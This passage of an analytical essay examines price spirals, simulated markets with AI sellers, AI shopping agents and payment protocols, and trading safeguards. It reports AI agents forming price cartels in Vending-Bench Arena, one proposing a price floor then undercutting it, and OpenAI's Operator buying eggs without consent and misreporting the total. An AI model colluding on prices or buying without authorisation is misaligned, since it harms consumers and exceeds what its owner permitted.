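None of these experiments showed an agent a price that was wrong by a factor of ten or more. In the bargaining experiment, no buyer had a budget above 1.2 times the retail price. In the main mock shop experiment, the random variation would more than double a product's price about once in a hundred times and would practically never multiply it by ten. The fly book's price had more than doubled after three rounds, so the shopping experiments cover only the beginning of a spiral like that one.

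The evidence can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite predictions about the rest of the climb. On the first reading, AI agents have a sense of normal prices that fixed rules lack. A language model's training text includes many mentions of what things cost, so the model may recognise $18.65 million as absurd for a textbook even if its owner never set a cap. The mock shop offers a hint of this. When Allouah and colleagues read agents' explanations for failing to choose the best listing, they found that some agents had noticed it but dismissed its price or rating as a "display error" or a "pricing error". An agent that suspicious might not have bought the 1p phones of December 2014.

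On the second reading, agents take whatever offers they can see as normal. The same explanations also support this reading, since other agents said they had chosen the "most common price point". The products in those tests were identical, so the only sign of an error was that one listing differed from the other seven. Distrusting the listing that differs protects a buyer when a single listing is inflated, but when most are inflated, it steers the buyer towards them and away from the one correct price.

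GPT-4o's estimate of the seller's cost for the Camry, $21,596, is exactly 80 per cent of the retail price it was given. It may have applied a standard profit margin without using any knowledge of what cars cost to supply. If so, a retail price ten times higher, $269,950, might have produced an estimate of $215,960. One example isn't enough to establish this, and the researchers had asked only for a plausible estimate.

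The mock shop could not have distinguished the two readings even with wilder prices, provided they were all wrong together. In the formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted, the chance of choosing product *j* is

exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where U is a product's attractiveness and the sum runs over all eight products on the page. Price enters U as β × ln(price), with β negative. Multiplying every price by ten changes each U by the same amount, β × ln(10), which cancels out of the fraction, so the formula predicts exactly the same purchases at ten times the cost. That result follows from having to buy something and says nothing about what an agent would do if it could decline.

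The second reading has more support for modest errors, because agents accepted inflated prices within their budgets, favoured common prices and took first offers. It is much less convincing for a textbook priced at $18.65 million. We guess that a capable agent would reject that price but could easily accept $300 for the same book, though no experiment described here tests either case.

In a simple test, researchers could show an agent eight listings for the same product, all at ten times the normal price, and let it decline to buy. Half the trials would use a familiar product, such as a popular phone, and half an invented one with no price history. An agent that can judge prices independently should refuse the phone, while one that relies on the listed prices should buy the cheapest listing in both cases. The test should also record whether the agent warns its owner. In the mock shop, the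 agents wrote down their suspicions only because they were instructed to explain each choice, and they still bought something.

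## Simulated markets with AI sellers

In a simulated market, sellers' programs set prices, buyers' programs react, and researchers can rerun the market under different rules. Prices respond to what other buyers and sellers do. That response is half of a repricing spiral, and tests of a single AI buyer leave it out. Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, and sometimes which rule causes it, but not how likely it is in real shops, because the designers chose the number of sellers, their costs and the shoppers' habits.

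### Price wars in IBM's simulations

IBM researchers simulated markets of pricing programs more than a decade before the fly book's price spiraled. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) modeled five sellers offering an identical product to 1,000 potential buyers. A quarter of the buyers picked a seller at random, and the rest used a shopbot, a program that finds the lowest price. Converted into dollars, the product cost the sellers $5, and every buyer would pay up to $10.

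In one version, each seller repeatedly chose the price that would earn it the most at that moment, assuming its rivals would not react. This usually meant undercutting the cheapest rival by two cents to win the shopbot users. Prices fell from $10 to about $5.31, at which point a seller could earn more by returning to $10. The others followed, and the price war started again.

The turning point is about $5.31, below which the cheapest seller earns more by giving up on the shopbot users and charging $10. Out of every 100 buyers, the cheapest seller serves the 75 shopbot users and five random shoppers. A seller charging $10 serves only five random shoppers but makes $5 on each, or $25 in total. The cheapest seller needs a margin of about 31 cents to make the same $25 from its 80 buyers.

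The buyers' cap therefore sets the top of the cycle and also affects the bottom. The first row of the table follows from the paper's settings, and we calculated the other rows by changing only the cap.

| Every buyer's price cap | Lowest price in the cycle | Average price over the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $5.31 | $7.66 |
| $20 | $5.94 | $12.97 |
| $100 | $10.94 | $55.47 |

Without a cap, prices in the cycle would have no upper limit, because a seller could always earn more from the random shoppers by raising its price. Comparing prices would not have helped the shopbot users, since all five sellers stay within a few cents of one another for most of each price war.

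That result depends on every buyer having the same cap. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000) spread the caps evenly between zero and a maximum. The price wars continued, but sellers raised prices back only to half the maximum, because a higher price would have lost too many of the random shoppers. Buyers with low caps therefore kept prices down for those willing to pay more. In another of their models, where sellers also chose which kinds of information to offer, price wars could leave buyers worse off even though some prices fell, because sellers crowded into the most profitable categories and stopped supplying the others.

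Sellers earned more with a cruder pricing rule, which kept moving a price in the same direction until profit fell, then reversed. Without communicating, five sellers using this rule in the 1999 simulation earned about 84 per cent of what a cartel charging the full $10 would have earned, compared with about half for the undercutters. But when Kephart and colleagues put one undercutter among four sellers using the cruder rule, the undercutter earned three times as much as each of the others. Every seller then had a reason to switch to undercutting, although all five would earn less if they all did.

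Kephart and colleagues also described an "endless pricing loop" that could arise if shops set prices only on request. If each of two bookshops checked the other's price before quoting its own, neither would ever give a quote. The fly book's loop had a similar cause, since each seller's program relied on the other's, but it produced a new price at every step.

### Five AI firms and fifty programmed shoppers

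IBM's undercutters knew their costs and never sold at a loss. In *Agent Bazaar*, a Princeton University senior thesis, Crow (2026) simulated a market with language models as sellers, and some of them priced themselves out of business.

Five AI-run firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days. Each started with $500, bought stock at $1 a unit and paid $2 a day in overheads. The 50 consumers were simple programs that bought from the cheapest firm they could see, with demand averaging 30 units a day. Depending on the setting, a consumer could see one, three or all five firms. The table shows what happened with three visible firms and no special instructions to the sellers. Each model had three runs, or 15 firms, and we converted the reported percentages into counts.

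| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 1.94 |

The Gemini and GPT firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. As firms failed, the survivors faced less competition and raised their prices. In most Gemini runs, a single firm ended up controlling supply. Only two Gemini firms survived across three markets, so at least one market must have ended with no sellers.

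A firm could stay in business without charging high prices. If the five firms had shared demand equally, each would have sold six units a day and needed a margin of about 11 cents a unit, before tax, to last the year. But a firm that sold everything at cost would have spent its $500 on overheads after 250 days. Matching a rival's price at or near cost would therefore also have put a firm out of business, though more slowly.

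Crow found that letting consumers see more prices made the instability worse, probably because it raises the reward for being the cheapest. If consumers see firms at random, the cheapest of the five wins a fifth of consumers when each sees one firm, three-fifths when each sees three, and all of them when each sees all five. Automated buyers that compare every offer would push a market towards the last case. In real shops, that pressure usually just makes goods cheaper, since most retailers know their costs and stop cutting prices before they go broke.

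Three runs show that such a collapse can happen, but give only a rough idea of how often. The difference between 13 failures and 10 could easily be chance, while the difference between 13 and none probably isn't. Even so, the five firms in each market rise and fall together, so the 15 firms are closer to three independent observations than to 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not keep prices steady in every setting, and its firms had the largest price swings in the experiment when consumers could see all five sellers.

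### Whether the shoppers would have paid any price

These consumers seem to have bought at any price, as a trader does with a market order. The simulation's published settings include the firms' starting cash, costs and tax rate, but no budget or maximum price for the consumers. If that list is incomplete, the consumers may have had a limit.

The price swings are some evidence that prices could go much higher than the final averages. In its most unstable setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a price volatility of 5.60. If that figure is an ordinary standard deviation in dollars, at least one price must have reached $11.20, because the standard deviation of prices that are never negative can't be more than half the highest price. This doesn't prove that a consumer paid $11.20, since a firm can ask for that price without selling anything.

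If buyers had no price cap, the surviving firms charged strikingly little. A lone seller whose buyers never refuse could ask for a million dollars, yet the final average prices stayed below four times cost. The models may have learned what ordinary goods cost, or they may have raised prices in small steps and the year ended too soon. Either way, AI sellers that could choose any price did not repeat the spiral that two fixed multipliers caused in the price of the fly book. It is also possible that the simulation's code contains a cap that isn't listed among the settings, in which case the buyers stopped the climb. Rerunning the same markets with a $3 cap and with none would settle whether a cap held prices down.

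A price cap could have helped only in the second half of the collapse, because a cap doesn't slow a fall in prices. Most of the other sellers were gone by the time a $3 cap would have blocked a purchase at $3.42. The buyer would have kept its money but gone without the product, at least until the surviving seller noticed its falling sales and lowered the price.

Agent Bazaar also included a used-car market in which language models did the buying. One fraudulent seller operated several of the 12 seller accounts and misdescribed its cars. Cautious buyers had instructions to pass if nothing offered good value, and a list of typical prices for each level of quality, from $2,500 to $9,000 for a car in poor condition and up to $50,000 for one in mint condition. The list is the kind of outside reference the programmed consumers lacked, and it should expose a price ten times too high. However, the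 experiment tested whether buyers could recognise false descriptions, not inflated prices. After further training, a small model detected 92 per cent of the fraudulent accounts, up from 88 per cent, and bought from them 11 per cent of the time. It bought from honest sellers only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

### Telling firms not to follow prices down

The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by instructing firms never to sell below unit cost plus overheads, not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as they expected to sell. The instructions also included each firm's two best past days, judged by profit and the health of the market. The researchers gave these instructions to none, one, three or all five of the firms.

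With Gemini 3 Flash and three visible firms, the instruction worked only when all five firms had it. Bankruptcies then fell below 20 per cent and prices became stable. When only three of the five had it, prices were less exploitative, but more than 80 per cent of the firms still went bankrupt. That is at least 13 of the 15 firms in the three runs. Only six of the 15 lacked the instruction, so at least seven of the nine instructed firms went bankrupt.

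Holding its price does little for a firm if customers can see a lower one. Suppose three firms hold their prices and two undercut them. A consumer who sees three of the five firms at random will see at least one undercutter nine times out of ten and buy from one. The other three firms share the remaining tenth of the demand, about one sale a day each, while paying $2 a day in overheads and buying stock that may not sell. These firms may also have disobeyed the instruction at times, as AI buyers sometimes disobey a budget.

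When each consumer saw only one firm, firms gained nothing by undercutting rivals, and markets with instructed firms ended with moderate prices, about 1.5 to 1.6 times cost for Gemini and 1.6 to 1.8 for Claude. GPT's prices were higher, at 2.6 to 3.0 times cost.

Training worked better than instructions, at least in short markets. The researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, to keep the market stable using reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour. The share of firms surviving rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the price settled near $2. Survival among firms without the stabilising role also rose, from zero to 68 per cent, apparently because fewer firms were left to join a round of undercutting.

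These training markets lasted only 32 days, so the survival rates cover less than a tenth of the year that the main experiment simulated. The other firms were fixed copies of the original model and never adapted to the trained one. A real competitor might learn that the trained firm won't match price cuts, then undercut it to take its customers. The trained model beat every other model tested, including far larger ones, on the researchers' combined score for both markets. This result is less impressive because the training rewarded much of what the score measures.

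The stable price of $2 was roughly 50 per cent more than the firms needed to cover their costs. Five firms that each sell six units a day need about $1.33 a unit, before tax. A firm that refuses to follow rivals below a certain price protects the market from collapse, but if all the firms do it, buyers lose much of the benefit of competition.

### Prices too ordinary to notice

AI sellers have also arranged such prices deliberately. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, several AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and TechFeed reports that the score depends only on the final bank balance. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a round in July 2026 in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others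 agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which saved customers only one cent a bottle compared with the agreed minimum. It finished first with about $7,400, according to TechFeed, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000.

Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* described another cartel, which Claude Opus 4.6 formed in an earlier round and in which the price of bottled water rose to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, two versions later, still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models had. But the later Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

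A $3 bottle of water is too unremarkable for anyone to photograph and send to a friend. A steady overcharge of this kind can get past price caps, comparisons between sellers and moving averages, whether the buyer is a person or a program.

Sellers' software can reach prices close to a cartel's without the sellers communicating. Kephart and colleagues gave two sellers a learning method called Q-learning, which estimates how today's price will affect both immediate and later profits. When both sellers put enough weight on the future, they ended each price war almost as soon as it began, and together earned about 97 per cent of what a cartel would have. Researchers still disagree about how far such results apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reviews simulations in which Q-learning raised prices above the competitive level, and others in which enough random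 experimentation with prices prevented this. It also covers one study in which programs that had learned to collude in training stopped doing so in a different market.

The same review cites evidence from German petrol stations. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28 per cent once both had adopted pricing software, while prices at stations without a local competitor did not change. Such an increase in margin can mean a very small increase in price. If a station made 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.60, the price would have risen by 2.8 cents a litre, or €1.40 for a 50-litre tank.

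## What automated buyers are in use and what they may spend

Software was setting prices on real shopping sites long before it began buying things there. Chen and colleagues estimated that by 2015 algorithms helped to set the prices of roughly a third of 1,600 top products on Amazon. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* still relied on that estimate in 2025. The share is probably higher now, because an industry selling pricing software has grown up since 2015. The estimate doesn't show how many of those products had two repricers reacting to each other.

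Buying is much less automated than selling. Companies use "agentic" both for software that asks a person before it pays and for software that pays without asking. Only the second kind is an automated buyer, and several of the best-known products always ask.

### Checkouts that wait for a person

Google's shopping tools let a user track an item and set how much to spend. When the price falls within that budget, Google notifies the user and, at some merchants, offers to complete the purchase. In *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Google promised to buy only after the user had confirmed the purchase and shipping details. It repeats on a help page that the user reviews everything before any transaction proceeds.

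According to another help page, a purchase through what Google calls agentic checkout fails if the price changes significantly after the user confirms. Investors who placed market orders in May 2010 had no such protection. Agentic checkout works only in the United States and with selected merchants. Google's newer Universal Cart, which collects items from several shops, also leaves payment to the user, who can pay "in a few taps", according to Talk Android's *Google Launches Universal Cart With AI Price Tracking and Checkout*.

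In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, though they still had to press a buy button. Stripe, which handled the payments, announced that American users could buy from Etsy sellers immediately and from over a million Shopify merchants soon. But on 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told investors that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, including ChatGPT, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

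OpenAI removed the feature the next day, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that fewer than 1 per cent of shoppers with access to the buy button used it, against an industry average of 3 to 4 per cent. In a statement quoted in The Keyword's *OpenAI drops plan for direct checkout inside ChatGPT*, OpenAI said purchases would move to apps. These are retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT, and in March 2026 only Instacart's could take payment there. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, ChatGPT went back to referring other retailers' shoppers to their websites, as search engines do.

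Competitors kept features similar to OpenAI's Instant Checkout. EMARKETER's *How payment providers should react to OpenAI’s Instant Checkout walkback* suggested that the AI search company Perplexity could try to make its Instant Buy the first widely used checkout inside a chat, which implies that none was widely used yet.

### Amazon's Auto Buy

Amazon's shopping assistant, formerly called Rufus and now Alexa for Shopping, can automatically buy a product once it reaches a target price the shopper has set. When Modern Retail tested the feature for its *Marketplace Briefing*, the assistant asked the user to confirm the pricing details and tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". The software then checks the price every 30 minutes for up to six months and places the order with the shopper's default payment method, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*. The shopper gets a notification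 and has 24 hours to cancel.

Amazon limits Auto Buy to one unit per item and 200 active requests, all for goods that Amazon ships from its own warehouses, according to Danny Deal Guru's *Amazon’s New Auto Buy Feature Automates Your Orders Based on Target Prices*. A shopper with 200 requests at $50 each could still spend $10,000 without approving any purchase as it happens.

A target price in dollars is a fixed cap, so an upward spiral can't make the shopper pay more than intended. It is less clear whether a request for a percentage discount, such as Amazon's example "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", limits the price in the same way. Suppose the headphones normally cost $100 and a spiral has taken them to $300. If the assistant converts a request made that day into a target of $210, the shopper could pay more than twice the normal price and believe it was a bargain. If it measures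 the discount from a list price that the seller can change later, there is no fixed cap. The confirmation step suggests that Amazon settles on a figure when the shopper makes the request, but we can't be sure.

Shoppers can protect themselves by asking for the product's price history, but only if they do so before setting the target. The history would show a recent jump from $100 to $300. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reported that Amazon was extending the history to a full year.

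Auto Buy poses more of a risk to sellers when prices fall. The penny prices of December 2014 lasted for at least an hour that evening, long enough for software that checks every 30 minutes to find them. Since a penny is below any sensible target, every active request for an affected product would have triggered an order. The one-unit limit would have stopped any one shopper from buying 95 board games this way, but a thousand shoppers watching the same game could have bought a thousand copies.

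The restriction to goods in Amazon's warehouses wouldn't have helped either, because those were the goods whose shipment sellers in 2014 had the most trouble stopping. The 24-hour cancellation period gives Amazon some time to notice an error if it holds the parcel that long, but that might not be enough. Palmer reported his penny phones to Amazon a day before the warehouse marked them as dispatched.

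ShopSavvy's *How to Use Auto-Buy on the Desktop App* describes a similar service that works with several retailers and charges $2 for each successful purchase. The shopper again chooses the product and the target price, and the software buys as soon as a retailer reaches that price.

Some of Amazon's automatic shopping features still require the customer to approve each purchase. Scheduled Actions can add pet food or paper towels to a cart every month, but the customer has to check out. Buy For Me orders from another shop's website after the customer taps a button. Subscribe & Save deliveries, however, arrive on a schedule unless the customer skips or changes them. People rarely think of a subscription as an automated buyer, but it is one, and it protects against a spiral only if its price is fixed or a large increase pauses the delivery.

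### Authorising a purchase in advance

A target price works for a known product in a known shop, but an AI agent that searches the web needs a way to prove to an unfamiliar merchant that its owner has agreed to the purchase. Google announced a standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. According to AP2's roadmap, the initial version covered purchases made with the user present. Version 0.2, which Google released in 2026, also lets an agent pay while the user is away, for instance by buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale.

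AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out how such a purchase works. The permissions are signed digital records called mandates.

1. The user gives the agent a task. The agent drafts two sets of conditions, one on what it may buy and from whom, and one on how it may pay.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the conditions to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or similar check. The user can then leave.
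3. The agent finds a merchant and fills a cart. The merchant signs a record of the cart, including the price.
4. The agent signs its approval of that particular cart and payment, and attaches the permissions the user signed earlier.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details, checks that the payment meets the user's conditions. If it does, the provider issues a token that can pay for this cart.
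6. The merchant checks the cart against the conditions on what the agent may buy, then starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the token, and the parties receive signed receipts.

In one of the documentation's examples, an agent has permission for one hour to spend up to $200 on a pair of gold sneakers, and it pays $199.

The protocol can therefore enforce a price cap, but it doesn't require one. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the agent to include its own cryptographic key in the user's permission and recommends the shortest practical expiry time, but a maximum amount is one of several optional conditions. The typical requests in the documentation do include a maximum, such as two concert tickets for no more than $1,000. But a user could approve a draft that names the item and leaves out the price. An agent with that kind of permission to buy a new copy of *The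 Making of a Fly* would effectively have placed a market order. Profnath's price of $18.65 million would have met every condition, leaving the user's credit limit as the main protection.

Permissions for repeated purchases have a similar gap. They can include a total budget, such as $1,000 for a year of monthly orders. But unless the user also limits each payment, a single overpriced order could use up the whole budget.

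Where there is a cap, AP2 enforces it better than an instruction like those in the bargaining experiments, because ordinary code must check the conditions. Its designers treat every language model as a potential attacker. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of trading systems, describes a 1993 experiment that supports this approach. Simulated traders bid at random, and a budget rule that forbade loss-making trades was enough to make their market almost as efficient as one with human traders. Random traders without the rule did much worse. A buyer with poor judgement can apparently do well if something else blocks its bad trades.

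Separating the two sets of conditions may also save the buyer money. The merchant receives the conditions on the goods, while the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor receive the conditions on payment. The merchant therefore doesn't need to know the buyer's limit when it sets the price, although the agent could still reveal it in conversation, as many agents did in the bargaining experiments.

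AP2 also lets one company take on several of these roles. A merchant may be its own credential provider, and then the firm that benefits from a high price also checks the buyer's cap.

Another weakness is that the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, and the sneaker example writes a $200 limit as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. If a developer copied that example and wrote software that reads limits in dollars, the sneaker limit would become $20,000. We know of no case where this has happened, and a test purchase should reveal the error.

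AP2's own limits are fixed sums, so they don't rise with a spiral. Developers can define new kinds of conditions if they specify how to check them, and a limit tied to market prices would rise with the spiral. A merchant or credential provider can also decline to proceed until the user returns to approve the final cart. AP2 suggests this for unclear requests, but a credential provider could also do it when a price looks absurd.

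### Card networks, stablecoins and business purchasing

Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry standards body that announced in April 2026 that it would develop specifications for purchases by agents. The alliance is also drawing on Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard contributed. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments, and that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand that April. Those transactions show that agents can connect to a card network, but not how often anyone uses the connection or whether a person approved each payment.

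Programs can also pay one another in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Aldridge lists a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase among the new standards for payments by agents, and AP2 includes sample code for an agent that pays through such a protocol, x402, while its user is away. A program can't spend more than its wallet holds, so the balance may cap the owner's loss even if the owner set no limit. The borrowers on Quoine's exchange lost this protection when the software charged them far more than they had.

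A business's automated buyer can be as simple as a warehouse system that reorders stock when it runs low. Price agreements with suppliers largely protect a firm from a spiral by fixing what it pays. A firm is more exposed if its software buys from whichever online seller is cheapest, or if it has promised goods to customers and must buy them at short notice. In either case, an employee who approves the annual budget may not see each price.

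The table compares the main systems that have published rules for approval and spending.

| System | Does a person approve each purchase? | Price limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agentic checkout | Yes | The user sets a budget and then confirms the purchase | Available in the US at selected merchants |
| ChatGPT's Instant Checkout | Yes | The user decides whether to press the buy button | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
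| Amazon's Scheduled Actions | Yes, if the task fills a cart | The user decides at checkout | Available in the US |
| Amazon's Auto Buy | No | The user sets a target price or discount | Available to Prime members |
| ShopSavvy's Auto-Buy | No | The user sets a target price | Available at participating retailers |
| AP2 version 0.2, user absent | No | Optional, and the user approves it in advance | Published for developers to build on |

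### The $31.43 eggs

The best-documented mistake by an AI shopping agent happened in February 2025. OpenAI had recently released Operator, which controlled its own web browser, to subscribers who paid $200 a month. The Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and it bought some instead, according to his article, which the NZ Herald republished.

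Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the grocery service Instacart, where Fowler had logged in for it without thinking about the credit card saved in his account. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

The eggs cost $13.19. Operator also paid $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag, for a total of $31.43. Operator told Fowler the total was $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

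Operator's more serious failure was buying the eggs without the user's consent, not overpaying for them. OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before a purchase, and the company admitted that this one fell short of its safeguards. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, also records the case as a purchase without consent. People remember the overpayment, and the essay on Schneier on Security, for instance, mentions a prototype that paid too much for eggs. But the cheapest order on Mercato would have cost at least $20, so Operator overspent by at most $11.43 compared with that option.

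A $15 limit on the price of the eggs would not have stopped the order, because most of the money went on fees, but a $15 limit on the total would have. AP2's maximum is safer because it applies to the final amount, whereas a target price for a product may not cover delivery.

The software that checks the limit also needs to read the actual charge. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator searched for a cheaper internet plan and reported one at $13 a month. It had missed a minus sign, and the plan actually cost $13 less than the $68 he was paying, or about $55. If Operator had used its own reading to check the plan against a $20 limit, the plan would have passed. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right and warned him that the price would go up later.

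The egg purchase also suggests that people can notice when software buys for them. Fowler's card company alerted him within minutes, independently of the agent and the shop. Auto Buy also sends a notification. Both alerts arrive quickly, but only after the purchase, and one for $31 is easier to ignore than one for $18.65 million.

Automated buyers can also choose the wrong goods. In *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (2026), law professor Bartholomew mentions a Wall Street Journal report on a trial in which an AI-powered vending machine lost money and stocked itself with a live fish. A price cap would not have prevented this, because a fish can be a bad purchase even at a normal price. The owner would have needed a list of permitted goods, which AP2 can also enforce.

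### What the usage figures leave out

Sales figures for an AI shopping assistant don't show how much it buys automatically. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Rufus Can Now Buy Things for You* credits Amazon's assistant with nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales in 2025. That total includes orders people placed themselves after asking the assistant a question, and automatic purchases through Auto Buy may account for very little of it.

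Bartholomew cites a survey by the consultancy Bain in which most consumers would not want an AI agent to complete a purchase autonomously. They may change their minds once the feature is convenient. Someone who rejects an "autonomous AI agent" in a survey may still tick a box to buy headphones at $50. Bartholomew also cites research suggesting that AI shopping assistants can increase spending and make customers less likely to return products. If the same is true of automatic purchases, many buyers won't cancel within the 24 hours they are allowed.

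An exact count of Auto Buy orders wouldn't show how many purchases no person sees. Some shoppers read the notification at once and others never open it, but if they let the order go ahead, the shop's records are the same. The number of purchases made during a spiral is even harder to estimate. Shoppers are most likely to set a target for products whose prices change often, and repricers cause many of those changes, so multiplying the share of products with automated prices by the share of purchases that software makes wouldn't give a reliable estimate.

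Reports of mistakes don't measure how often they happen. The egg purchase became public because it happened to a journalist who was testing the software and had alerts switched on. Someone who overpaid by $3 for paper towels would probably never notice.

Card networks may soon have better data on automated buyers. AP2 lets a payment carry a signal that an AI agent made it, and banks and card networks can see that signal. The banks and networks could count how many such payments had no user present, how many had a maximum amount, and how close the charges came to that maximum. Purchases made by simple rules like Auto Buy would need the same kind of label, or the count would miss automated buyers that use no AI agent.

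## Price limits, trading pauses and the power to undo a sale

Amazon's Auto Buy gives the shopper 24 hours to cancel, so a person can review the purchase only after it is made. Rules can also add safeguards at other stages, by letting a marketplace hold back a suspicious listing, an exchange stop trading for a few minutes, or a bank return the money. American share markets adopted several such rules after the crash of 6 May 2010, and the rules have since been tested on at least one morning of severe turmoil. That record is the best evidence of what rules can do when nobody checks each price.

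### Limits on what a seller may ask

The easiest place to stop a spiral is inside the repricer. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in “Gullible” Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz 2026), a note in the Stanford Law Review, lists four settings that standard repricers for online shops generally include: which competitor to follow, how far above or below that competitor to price, a floor and a ceiling. A ceiling at bordeebook would have stopped the fly book's climb. But the sellers who most need a ceiling are the ones who haven't thought to set one, and a limit inside a program can fail along with the program. In December 2014, RepricerExpress somehow failed to apply the minimum prices its clients had set.

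A marketplace can also run its own check on prices. Amazon, which in early 2010 had no procedure for catching high prices, now tells sellers that it may deactivate an offer if it suspects a pricing error. The seller can restore the offer by correcting the price or the minimum and maximum allowed. Such a check needs something to compare the price with. A popular phone has months of sales at a steady price, but an out-of-print book may have had no recent sales, and the only other new copy may be priced by the same loop.

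False alarms also limit how strict the filter can be. Suppose sellers on a marketplace make 100 million price changes a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 10,000. Each day, 10,000 honest sellers would have to confirm a price before they could sell anything. Many would automate the confirmation, which would defeat its purpose.

Share exchanges had an easier job, because a heavily traded share has a going price at every moment. From 6 December 2010, the SEC (2010) effectively banned stub quotes. Under the rules approved in the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes* (2010), a market maker must keep its prices within a set distance of the best prices in the country. For the larger shares and some exchange-traded funds, the distance is 8 per cent during most of the day and 20 per cent near the open and close. For everything else it is 30 per cent. If the market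 moves, a quote may drift another 1.5 percentage points before the market maker has to reset it.

So when the best offer for a share is $40, a market maker can ask no more than $43.20 in the middle of the day, and must lower its price if the gap reaches $3.80. One exchange, NYSE Arca, had to abolish a standard order type that let market makers post stub quotes without choosing a price. The order bid a penny and offered shares at twice the previous day's closing price.

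The band's familiar weakness is that it moves with the market. Under the same order, Nasdaq could post a market maker's quotes automatically and replace each one after somebody traded against it. If no other offers remained, it based the new quote on the last sale price. A run of market orders to sell could therefore push a $40 share down to $36.80, then to $33.86, without any quote breaking the rules. For a $40 share with a 30 per cent band, two such steps would cut the price to $19.60. A limit tied to recent prices stops a sudden jump to $100,000, but stopping a quick succession of smaller moves takes a second rule.

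### Pausing the trade

That second rule was a circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when a price moves too far too fast. In June 2010 the SEC (2010) approved a five-minute pause in any covered share whose price had moved 10 per cent or more in the previous five minutes. The pause applied on every American exchange at once, so that trading could not move to another one. It was meant to attract new buyers and sellers and give them time to find a reasonable price. Older circuit breakers covered the market as a whole, but none had tripped on 6 May because the overall fall was too small.

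At first the new rule covered only shares in the S&P 500, although exchange-traded funds had suffered most of the damage in May. Regulators added some funds within months and the remaining listed shares and funds in June 2011.

The 2010 rule had a more basic fault, which the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* describes. A trade at a bad price triggered the pause, so the pause always came too late for the first victim. It also meant that one erroneous trade could halt a share that had nothing wrong with it. In 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which the exchanges introduced in two phases from April 2013. It works in this order:

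1. The system takes the share's average price over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that average, usually of 5, 10 or 20 per cent depending on the share's price. The band doubles near the open and close.
3. Nobody can trade outside the band.
4. If the price hasn't moved back inside within 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

With a 5 per cent band, a share that has averaged $40 can't sell for more than $42, whatever instructions the buyer gave. The band turns every market order into an order with a limit, the protection many investors lacked in May 2010. It can also prevent the first bad trade, whereas the 2010 rule it replaced took effect only after one had happened.

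The SEC also barred brokers from giving customers unfiltered access to an exchange, and a paper from the NYSE mentions the price checks that brokers now run under that rule. Like a price cap, these checks work at the point of purchase, but they apply even if the customer forgets to set a cap.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

Limit up-limit down had its hardest test on Monday 24 August 2015, when share prices were already falling sharply. The most heavily traded American fund was down more than 5 per cent before the market opened at 9.30am, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Trading halted 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and more than 80 per cent of the halts were in exchange-traded products, according to its *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

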